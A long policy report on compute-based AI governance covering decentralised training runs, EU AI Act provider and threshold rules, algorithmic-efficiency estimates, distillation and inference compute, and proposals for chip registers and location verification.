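The formula is easy to apply to a run like Covenant-72B because the organisers published the model's size and the amount of data. So openness can make measurement easier, even when nobody has a full list of the chips.

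Compute totals are harder to assign when different groups train the same model in turn, as happened when INTELLECT-2's participants built on Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a group that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the group cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

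This test applies to each modifier separately. If several unrelated groups each used less than a third of the original run's compute, none would become a provider under the test, even if together they used more than the original run. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the test and that it may change its approach as the technology develops.

### Who counts as the provider

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A provider need not charge for the model or have an office in the EU. A company that trains its model across ten sites is therefore the provider wherever the sites are. Someone who only contributes chips to another organisation's run does not place the model on the market, and so is probably not a provider.

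The European Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider when different individuals or organisations develop a model for a collaborative or consortium. The provider may instead be the collaborative or consortium itself, which the Commission will assess case by case. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

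On this reading, Covenant AI is probably the provider of Covenant-72B. It organised the run and released the model, and under the guidelines, making a model available for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The run also used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 level at which the Commission generally regards a language model as "general-purpose". The resulting duties would be fairly light, because the act exempts free, openly licensed models below the systemic-risk level from most documentation. Their providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

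The guidelines have no example of a protocol without a coordinator. Suppose anonymous contributors run software that automatically assigns the work, checks it and pays for it. The programmers may have left the project before the run began, and the contributors may know nothing about one another. The Commission could argue that the contributors are collectively a "body" that developed the model. That would legally establish a provider, but there might still be nobody to send the notification or pay a fine.

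A regulator might do better to pursue whoever brings the model to European users. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product for that market anyway, that company already counts as the provider. The Commission or a court would have to extend this approach to cases where nobody can identify the developer. Even then, the duty would begin only when someone offered the model in Europe, after the training run had finished.

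Shared ownership may also leave more people to question than it first appears. In *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger points out that someone must still decide what a model with many owners will do, who may use it and who answers for harm. Anyone with real power over those decisions could be held legally responsible, though identifying them could take a long investigation.

### Models that no participant holds in full

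At the end of an ordinary run, at least one party has the finished model, usually as a set of files. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train and run a model without any participant ever holding all its parameters, or weights. The researchers work at Pluralis, the startup behind the Agora run, and want contributors to be able to charge for access to the model and share the revenue. If contributors could take the whole model, they could run it themselves and nobody would need to pay the network.

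The method starts from pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds one stage of the model. This alone offers weak protection, since a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage. The designers therefore make neighbouring stages change their parameters from time to time in ways that cancel out. One stage multiplies its outgoing parameters, V, by a random matrix T. The next stage multiplies its incoming parameters, U, by the inverse of T:

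(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

The model as a whole works as before, and both machines then delete T.

Single numbers can stand in for the matrices. If V is 6 and U is 5, their product is 30. A change with T = 2 turns them into 12 and 2.5, and another with T = 5 turns those into 60 and 0.5. The product stays 30. But a participant who copied V at the start and U at the end would get 6 × 0.5 = 3, and the combined model would produce nonsense.

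Long and colleagues tested this on models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models' predictions were almost exactly the same. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed a finished model's responses by 3%, and the method added 1.6% to training time. The researchers also tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched stages by training it further, which took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch.

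The protection assumes that no participant or coalition controls much of the network. The Agora run would not have met this condition, because Pluralis had machines in every stage. The test models were also tiny compared with Covenant-72B, so the results are better evidence that the idea is sound than that a large network could rely on it.

An unextractable model would be safer in some ways, because nobody could leak its files or remove its safeguards by retraining a private copy. But an inspector could not demand a copy either, and would have to test the model through the network. The model would also fall outside the EU's open-source exemption, which requires public parameters and free access. Its provider would therefore have to produce the full technical documentation, but the model might not have an identifiable provider.

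### Stopping a run

When a company trains a model across several sites, an authority can send an order to the company's management. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gained the power in August 2026 to order recalls, impose fines and require companies to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. However, taking a model off the market through a recall is different from halting a training run.

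Physical intervention becomes less effective as a company spreads a run across more sites. Cutting the power to a data centre stops a run that takes place entirely inside it. If the run is spread across several sites using a method like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites would carry on training. An authority would then have to act at every site or depend more on the company's cooperation.

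When a run has many independent contributors, there may be nobody who can order it to stop. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, calls this the "no-off problem". Long, who founded Pluralis, advocates this approach to training but considers the no-off problem its most significant long-term risk. He says that all participants would have to withdraw their machines within a short time, though strictly it would be enough if the remaining machines could no longer hold the whole model. In a large network with many copies of each stage of the model, this could still mean persuading nearly everyone to leave.

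Contributors would also have a financial reason to stay. In Long's design, they receive part-ownership of the model in proportion to their work, so a more capable model earns them more. Stopping the run would require existing contributors to give up that income and potential newcomers to turn it down.

Long discusses an emergency measure in which outsiders join the run and deliberately submit bad updates. This could work if the network checks only a sample of the work and relies on financial penalties to deter cheating. If the network could verify all work almost perfectly and with little overhead, disrupting the communication links might be the only remaining option. Better security for contributors would therefore make the network harder for anyone else to stop.

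The problem extends to using a model after training. Kryś and colleagues observe that running a model at scale, even one whose parameters have been published, still takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters where authorities can intervene. A network that ran the model on its members' machines would remove this point of control. Early versions were slow. Long cites Petals, a volunteer system that generated up to six tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model.

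No completed run has come close to having no off switch. The table lists the main decentralised projects, with Orion-100B for comparison.

| Run | Organiser | Who could contribute | What the run depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100s in total | The organiser's approval of participants |
| Consilience | Nous Research | Approved participants | The organiser's approval of participants |
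| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Anyone with at least eight B200 chips | A validator and Cloudflare's storage |
| Agora | Pluralis | Owners of machines that passed its admission checks | Pluralis's own machines in the first and last stages |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | Nobody else | Chips that Macrocosmos rented |

In each case a government could have approached a known company, so the no-off problem is still a forecast. It deserves attention before a fully decentralised system exists because, as Kryś and colleagues note, some projects explicitly aim to build one.

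### Does decentralised training defeat compute governance?

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argued in 2024 that decentralised training adds to problems that compute thresholds already had. Because compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Raising it exempts efficient small models that can do what large ones used to do. Decentralised training makes it harder for the state to tell how large a run is. Ball concludes that governments should assume they do not control AI development and prepare institutions to cope with its effects. He fears that strict controls would drive development out of sight, as prohibition did to the drug trade.

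Ball said it was unclear whether a run could span data centres with different owners, how far apart they could be, or whether it could mix types of chip. Later work has shown at small scale that runs can cross owners, long distances and chip types. Covenant-72B combined chips from many owners, NVIDIA trained a model across 1,000 kilometres, and Google mixed two generations of its own chips. These results strengthen Ball's argument as a warning about detection. It is less convincing as an argument against thresholds in general, because a law that counts a model's total compute still applies to a known developer who spreads out a run.

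Transformer reaches a more reassuring conclusion because few companies have enough chips. The completed runs mostly support it. Covenant-72B stayed far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the largest models came from companies that any government could name. But the argument is about frontier models, which passed the EU's fixed threshold some time ago. A decentralised network could cross it while remaining far behind the leading companies, and a list of frontier developers would not help a regulator find that network. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder because it needs less communication. INTELLECT-2, which used hundreds of contributed machines, suggests that this concern is justified.

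A determined developer might not need public contributors. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that training runs above current thresholds look feasible on hardware kept below reporting limits, at extra cost. Rahman wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

Kryś and colleagues agree that oversight will get harder but argue that compute still matters. Low-communication training allows chips to be spread across more places, but it needs at least as many of them. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralised projects discover. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful. Covenant-72B fits this view well, since each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Agora run fits it less well because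 most of its machines had consumer graphics cards, but it was also much smaller.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to governing AI as a separate thing. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that "AI" is a label for what a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software can do. A longer summary adds that no clear line separates AI governance from governance of that system. Proposals to control AI would then either fail or require an extraordinary centralisation of power.

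This objection is strongest against attempts to monitor every contributor to a run like Agora. Most of Agora's 330 machines were of a kind that people also buy for games, and monitoring all such machines would mean monitoring ordinary computing. The objection is weaker against current laws, which place duties on a few developers and leave most computer owners alone. Specialised AI chips are also much easier to separate from general computing than Mueller's broad description implies.

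Pluralis's founder, Long, argued in a 2024 paper that open protocols would reduce the risks of advanced AI, contrary to the view of most safety researchers. He argued that contributors would know the training data and methods, so a developer would find it harder to hide dangerous behaviour in a model. Companies would also have less reason to race if cooperation produced better models than competition, and countries that cannot afford a frontier model could own part of one. Finally, he argued that if no one could extract the model, its owners would have to agree to changes.

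Much of this depends on protocols becoming larger than companies. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Long points to Bitcoin, whose machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts, roughly a seventieth as much. No AI network has attracted comparable investment, and the most powerful one Epoch AI found was far slower than a leading data centre. Until a protocol can compete with the largest companies, it gives them little reason to stop racing. If one overtook them, the no-off problem would apply to the world's most capable model. Long's point about transparency has better support, since Covenant AI disclosed far more about its run than most commercial developers do.

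A more modest argument for decentralised training is that it could spread power. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could make people and countries less dependent on a few AI companies. Owners of private data could also train a model together without sharing their data. Covenant-72B delivered part of this benefit, because anyone can download and modify the model. But only a small group contributed to each round, all with equipment most people can't afford, and Covenant AI designed the rules.

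Kryś and colleagues propose judging decentralisation by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models. They take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. If decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time, governments may not need to intervene. Covenant-72B added little marginal risk because it performed about as well as a model Meta had given away in 2023.

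## Progress that training compute does not measure

Covenant-72B needed less compute than Llama 2 70B largely because of better data and training recipes. Any developer can make such gains, whether training on one site or many, so models can become more capable while their training compute stays flat or falls. Developers can get the same result by changing a model's design, adding reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, using more compute for each answer, or building a model for one narrow field.

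### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually track it by estimating how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level. Effective compute combines this gain with the actual size of a run:

E = C × a^t

Here C is actual training compute in FLOP, a is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and t is the number of years since a reference year. If a is 3 and the reference year is 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25. In other words, it should produce a model about as capable as a 2024 run nine times its size. By the same reasoning, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 takes much less two years later:

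10^25 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A compute threshold is based only on training compute. If a model just reached the EU's threshold in 2024, a developer could reproduce it in 2026 with about a ninth of that compute, too little to trigger the duty to notify.

The assumed gain of 3 is close to the older estimate of 2.8 times a year in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. The best recent estimate, from Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10 times a year once reinforcement learning and other late stages of training are included. At that rate, matching the 2024 model in 2026 would take only 10^23 FLOP. The essay gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, and describes the evidence as poor.

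*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also gives a figure of 10 times a year, but for the growth of effective compute. It multiplies the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5), more spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3) to get about 11, which it rounds down to 10. Only the figure for algorithms corresponds to *a*.

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers have little data for measuring the trend. They need each model's capability, release date and training compute, and companies often keep training compute secret. Some trend lines are based on a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that one implied an absurd gain of 30,000 times a year.

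The gain also depends on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, and surveyed other work for those they had not tested. At small scale, all the innovations together accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

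Much of the missing gain appeared only in larger runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this pattern to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, but no experiment went above 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of that scale. If the result holds, part of the measured progress came from using the same few ideas in ever larger runs, and a developer with little compute would benefit much less from those ideas.

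Estimates also differ in what they count as an improvement. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He attributes much of the rest to better data and to tuning software for particular chips. His example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at a six-hundredth of the training cost. Byrnes guesses that this breaks down as follows:

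6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only improvements in learning methods and data reduce the number of operations. On Byrnes's figures, the FLOP count fell about 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, while the cost fell much faster. He says he is not an expert and wrote the essay quickly, but his distinction between operations and cost is useful because compute thresholds are set in operations.

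The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run that reaches each capability level over time. It estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how the levels are combined. This is close to what a regulator needs to know, since a threshold has to catch the smallest run that can produce a worrying model. But developers who are catching up can learn from the leaders' models, so the estimate is a poor guide to how fast the leaders improve.

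*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that the compute needed to reach the same capability differs by up to 61-fold between developers, which a single value of *a* does not reflect. Finally, some estimates mix training with use. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) averages four sources to get 2.5 times a year, but half the weight is on the falling cost of running models.

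The table applies each rate to a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | FLOP needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Innovations at small scale, 2012–2023 | At most 1.5 | At least 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli | Average of training and running costs | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, older estimate | Pre-training of language models | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
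| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | All training, including late stages | 10 (range 2–50) | 10^23 (range 4 × 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^24) |
| MIRI, upper figure | Smallest run to reach each level | 60 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The choice of rate matters a great deal. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A fast card has a peak speed of around 10^14 FLOP/s, and at 40% of that it would perform about 1.3 × 10^21 operations in a year. If a dangerous model had needed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, one card could train its equivalent in a year after about four years of tenfold annual gains, eight years of threefold gains, or more than twenty years at the small-scale rate. These estimates ignore memory limits and hardware improvements. Gundlach and colleagues would expect progress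 to be slowest at the scale of a single card, which is a reason to doubt the shorter times. However, their work leaves out better data and late-stage training, both of which could help small developers.

### Marin and models that use only part of themselves

Training compute is easy to miscount for some new designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can store a lot in its parameters while using only a small fraction of them for each token.

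*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a recent example, a training run launched in August 2026 by Open Athena, a nonprofit that builds AI in the open. The project had ten full-time staff, and the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife paid for the computing. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and Open Athena planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens. Pre-training was due to finish on 1 December, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

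The N in 6ND should be the number of active parameters, because the chips do no arithmetic with the others:

C ≈ 6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a quarter of the EU's threshold. Counting all 535 billion parameters would give 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the threshold. An outsider who knew only the model's total parameter count would therefore wrongly conclude that Open Athena had to notify the Commission.

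The team measured the benefit of this design on an earlier model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The new recipe was 6.7 times faster in theory than the dense one, in which every parameter works on every token, and 3.6 times faster on the Google chips that ran it. If the theoretical gain also applied to the larger model, a dense model of the same quality would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. The design reduced chip time less than it reduced arithmetic, so a developer using a new design may find it easier to stay below a compute threshold than to avoid detection by a count of chips.

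### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

California, New York and the EU all count reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, but their thresholds don't reflect that a FLOP used at this stage can add much more capability than another FLOP of pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on late-stage training of a smaller model. A regulator that ranked the two by compute would have put GPT-5 lower.

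OpenAI's first reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Frontier training compute has also kept growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so the new method added to the effect of larger runs.

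Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count from the hardware, because the chips reach a different fraction of their peak speed at each stage of training. *Thomson* (2026) applies the European Commission's hardware-based method to models trained partly on legal tasks, and estimates this fraction separately for each stage. The chips reached about 85% of peak speed during continued training on text, but only 35% in the first stage of reinforcement learning. A developer that used the higher figure throughout would therefore count about 2.4 times the compute it used in that reinforcement learning stage.

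### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The student needs little compute because it learns from a teacher that has already been trained.

Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write 100 billion tokens and then trains a model of 8 billion parameters on them. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes 6:

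Writing: 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^11 ≈ 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP

Training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11 ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

The total is about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training Llama itself took about 440 times as much compute. Under a threshold that applied only to the student's training, only the smallest of these figures would count.

The EU's 2025 guidelines go further. They count the compute used to generate synthetic data and, when a provider distils or compresses a larger model, that model's training compute as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). On that basis, the small model above would total about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and pass the threshold.

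This works well when a company shrinks its own model, but it is harder to apply when an outsider buys many answers from another company's service. The outsider may not know the teacher model's size or training compute, and the company may not know what the answers are for.

The guidelines treat modified models differently depending on who modifies them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, explains that later development by the original provider remains part of the same model, so the compute it uses counts towards that model's total. An outsider has duties only after exceeding the one-third threshold, and even then the European Commission limits the required documentation to the changes and the new training data.

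A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore spend 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP improving that model, more than the threshold for an entirely new one, without becoming a provider under this test. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could take a different view of such a case.

### More computing for each answer

Inference compute is the computing power spent when people use a trained model. Each token that Marin generates, for example, takes about 2 × 23 billion FLOP, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 4.6 × 10^13 FLOP. Working through 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take 100 times as much, and doing that 100 times for the same problem would take 10,000 times as much. The extra work can produce better answers, but Marin's training compute stays at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

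*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice all place no duty on inference. It suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can sample many answers or reason for longer. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Developers can also add capability without new training by connecting a model to tools, memory and other software, known as scaffolding, so that it can carry out long tasks.

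The cost of each use limits this route. Tadepalli cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If the reverse also holds, a developer that cut training compute 100-fold would have to spend 10 to 100 times as much on every answer. That may be acceptable for a few valuable problems, but serving millions of people this way would take a very large number of chips.

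However, this limit is weakening quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

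The 13-fold figure should not go into the formula for effective compute, because it reflects prices as well as technology. Costs fell about 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge more for a new capability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and put the remaining gain at about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks this gain comes mostly from distillation, in which companies train small models on the output of larger ones. For regulators, this means that a use of AI too expensive for most people one year may be cheap the next, even if no new model has passed a threshold.

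### Biology and other specialised models

A model for a single field can be useful with far less compute than a general one. Open Athena reports that MarinDNA, its 1-billion-parameter model for genetic sequences, is competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 after about 1,980 times less training compute. A reduction that large would cut a training run from 10^25 FLOP to about 5 × 10^21. The comparison covers tasks such as scoring genetic variants, and doing well at them is far from being able to design a dangerous organism.

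US Executive Order 14110 allowed for this problem with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold lapsed when the order was revoked. The EU has no equivalent threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video, so a model that produces only DNA sequences would usually fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute it used.

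### More radical designs

Small recursive models show how little compute a narrow problem can need. A recursive model passes its draft answer through the same network repeatedly, improving it each time. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) tests one with 7 million parameters, less than a fifty-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, on Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI benchmark's visual puzzles.

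*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) trains small recursive models on six types of pencil puzzle. Its simplified design solved 7.6 percentage points more of the 393 test puzzles than the earlier design. Each training run made 242,300 updates, each on 768 puzzles of 100 squares, for a total of about 1.9 × 10^10 tokens. The network has 7 million parameters and passes over each puzzle about 15 times, so a run used at most around 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold.

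These results are weak evidence about general-purpose AI. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that earlier work relied on a small set of algorithmic benchmarks, mostly Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. The models train on the same kinds of puzzle they are tested on, and a model that can fill in a Sudoku grid may not be able to write a program or plan an experiment.

The NanoGPT speedruns are closer to ordinary language model training. Participants compete to train a small model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. Some gains come from better learning methods, but others leave the FLOP count unchanged. Byrnes mentions a 9% gain in speed in 2024 from updating a standard software library.

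Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 attempts by 18 AI models at a version of the contest focused on the optimizer, the part of the software that adjusts the parameters. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record in just under nine days. This suggests that the search for more efficient methods will become cheaper, although a method that helps a tiny model may not help a large one much.

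There is less evidence for two other ideas, diffusion language models and neuromorphic chips. Diffusion language models fill in or refine many tokens at once, whereas ordinary models generate them one at a time. Their main attraction is faster generation, which would lower inference costs. Their training compute counts towards a threshold in the usual way. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by passing pulses between artificial neurons, and many compute only when a pulse arrives. A FLOP count would be a poor measure of this work, but no leading developer is known to have trained a large language model on such chips.

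### Could a brain-like method need very little compute?

Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that, unlike language models, would not depend on large collections of human-written data for its abilities and would need very little compute to reach human-level general intelligence from scratch, if implemented efficiently. Researchers could then test new versions quickly, because each experiment would use little compute.

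He also expects progress to be sudden, because he thinks researchers who find a new approach soon get close to the best it can do with the data and hardware they have. He thinks language models followed this pattern, with the Transformer as a large step and later changes to the core method adding less than a tenfold improvement. If a brain-like method did the same, a regulator would have little time between the first promising results and a very capable system, and the runs involved might all stay well below a threshold.

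The human brain makes the low compute figure conceivable. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, a common but very uncertain estimate, twenty years of learning would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, only slightly more than Covenant-72B used. But this estimate leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, and nobody knows how to write the brain's learning method as a program. Byrnes himself calls the history of language models fairly weak evidence for his view.

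A common reply is that large developers would gain most from any new method, since they could copy it and run it with far more compute. The evidence so far supports this. Gundlach and colleagues found the largest efficiency gains in the largest runs, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute. The latter study also found that some efficiency gains stay inside the companies that make them, so small developers may have to wait for them.

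The argument that large companies would stay ahead is convincing, but developers behind them could still build dangerous systems. If 10^23 FLOP were enough to build one, a regulator would have to worry about runs of that size even if a large company could build a better system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that past gains favoured large runs because companies were looking for gains there. It suggests that developers facing a long-term limit on compute might find methods that make better use of small runs. A strict cap on training compute could therefore encourage research that makes the cap less effective.

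## Tracking chips instead of training runs

A developer can spread a training run across many sites or make it more efficient, but the run still needs chips, and spreading it out usually increases how many. Rahman estimates that spreading a 10^25 FLOP run over many small sites with ordinary internet connections would roughly triple the cost of its hardware. A government that knew where the world's AI chips were could look for large groups of them that nobody had accounted for, whatever training method their owners used.

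Much of the work on chip tracking began as a response to smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Ansari points out that the restrictions give officials no way to confirm who uses a chip after the sale, or to notice that it has passed through a third country.

### What a chip register would record

A chip register is a record of who owns AI chips, where they are and when they change hands. Fist and Grunewald proposed one in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), with compulsory reports when someone holds, transfers or decommissions a chip. Scher and colleagues took up the idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Both are researchers' proposals. A working register might follow each chip through four stages:

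1. At manufacture, the designer gives the chip an identity number and records its model, speed and memory. The factory separately reports how many working chips it made, so officials can compare the totals.
2. At the first sale, the seller and the buyer each report the identity number, the date and the address where the chip will run.
3. At every later transfer, the old and new owners both file a report. If only one of them does, the regulator asks the other why.
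4. At scrapping, the owner reports that the chip has failed or retired, and a recycler confirms its destruction.

The regulator would compare these reports and send inspectors to count chips. In the United States this would probably be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. For each owner, the sum is

expected chips = last count + received − transferred − scrapped

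Suppose a company had 10,000 chips at the last count and has since received 2,000, transferred 1,500 and scrapped 300. It should now have 10,200. If an inspector finds 9,900, the missing 300 may be away for repair, someone may have forgotten to report a sale, or the chips may have been stolen or smuggled. The gap is a reason to ask the company what happened, but it isn't evidence that anyone has trained a model. Even a perfect count doesn't show what the owner is using the chips for, so inspectors need other methods to find that out, such as reports from cloud companies.

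### How accurate a register would have to be

An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak, completes roughly 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. To reach the EU's threshold in that time, a developer needs

10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 2,900 chips

Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025. A register that was 99% complete would be a good one by the standards of most official inventories, but it would miss 157,000 of them, about 54 times the 2,900 that the run needs. To miss fewer than 2,900, the register could omit no more than about one chip in 5,400.

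The number of chips needed depends on the size and length of the run. About 790 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP over a full year. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, or one in 540. If scattering the run tripled the hardware needed, 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take 8,700 chips, or one in 1,800.

The task is easier than these figures make it look, because the missing chips would not all be held by the same group. Scattered record-keeping errors, such as mistyped serial numbers and lost invoices, do not give anyone enough chips for a training run. The regulator needs to rule out one group holding several thousand missing chips, and audits can help. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, of which 2,900 are gone. If an inspector asks to see 100 chosen at random, the chance that all 100 are there is 0.971^100, or about 5%. A random check of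 100 chips from the whole world's stock would almost certainly find none missing, so audits work best one owner at a time, starting with the largest.

Smugglers already move chips in large quantities. A press release from Senator Mike Rounds' office, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. At $25,000 per H100, the price Rahman uses, $100 million would buy 4,000 chips. The real number would be lower if the money also paid for servers and the smugglers' margin, but it could still be close to what a 10^25 FLOP training run needs.

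Chips already sold are the largest gap in a register. A regulator could partly reconstruct their history from manufacturers' sales records and require current owners to declare what they hold, but resold chips would be difficult to trace. If 5% of the 15.7 million chips in Epoch AI's figure were never registered, 785,000 would be missing. These would matter less as they wore out and faster chips replaced them, but that would take years. Until then, a register could not rule out a training run just above the EU's threshold. It would be more useful for detecting large diversions of chips and training runs at or above California's threshold.

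### Checking where a chip is

Records show only where an owner says a chip is. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) proposes checking this from the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and replies at once. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is unpredictable, and the signature shows which chip sent it. The server then calculates the greatest possible distance:

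d = v × t ÷ 2

Here t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal. The signal cannot travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. It is probably within 1,000, since light in optical fibre is about a third slower. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China.

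A fast reply can confirm that a chip is near its approved location, but a slow reply cannot prove that the chip has left, because a congested network also causes delay. Using several servers narrows the area, though usually only to a region, not a particular building.

One chip that stops replying has probably failed, but Rahman argues that many chips doing so would alert the authorities. This warning sign is useful only if most chips take part. According to Rahman, current hardware lacks these mechanisms, and manufacturers can add them later only to chips with suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. That may be too pessimistic for the newest chips, since NBC News reports that Nvidia announced technology in December 2025 that could meet some of the requirements of a proposed US tracking law.

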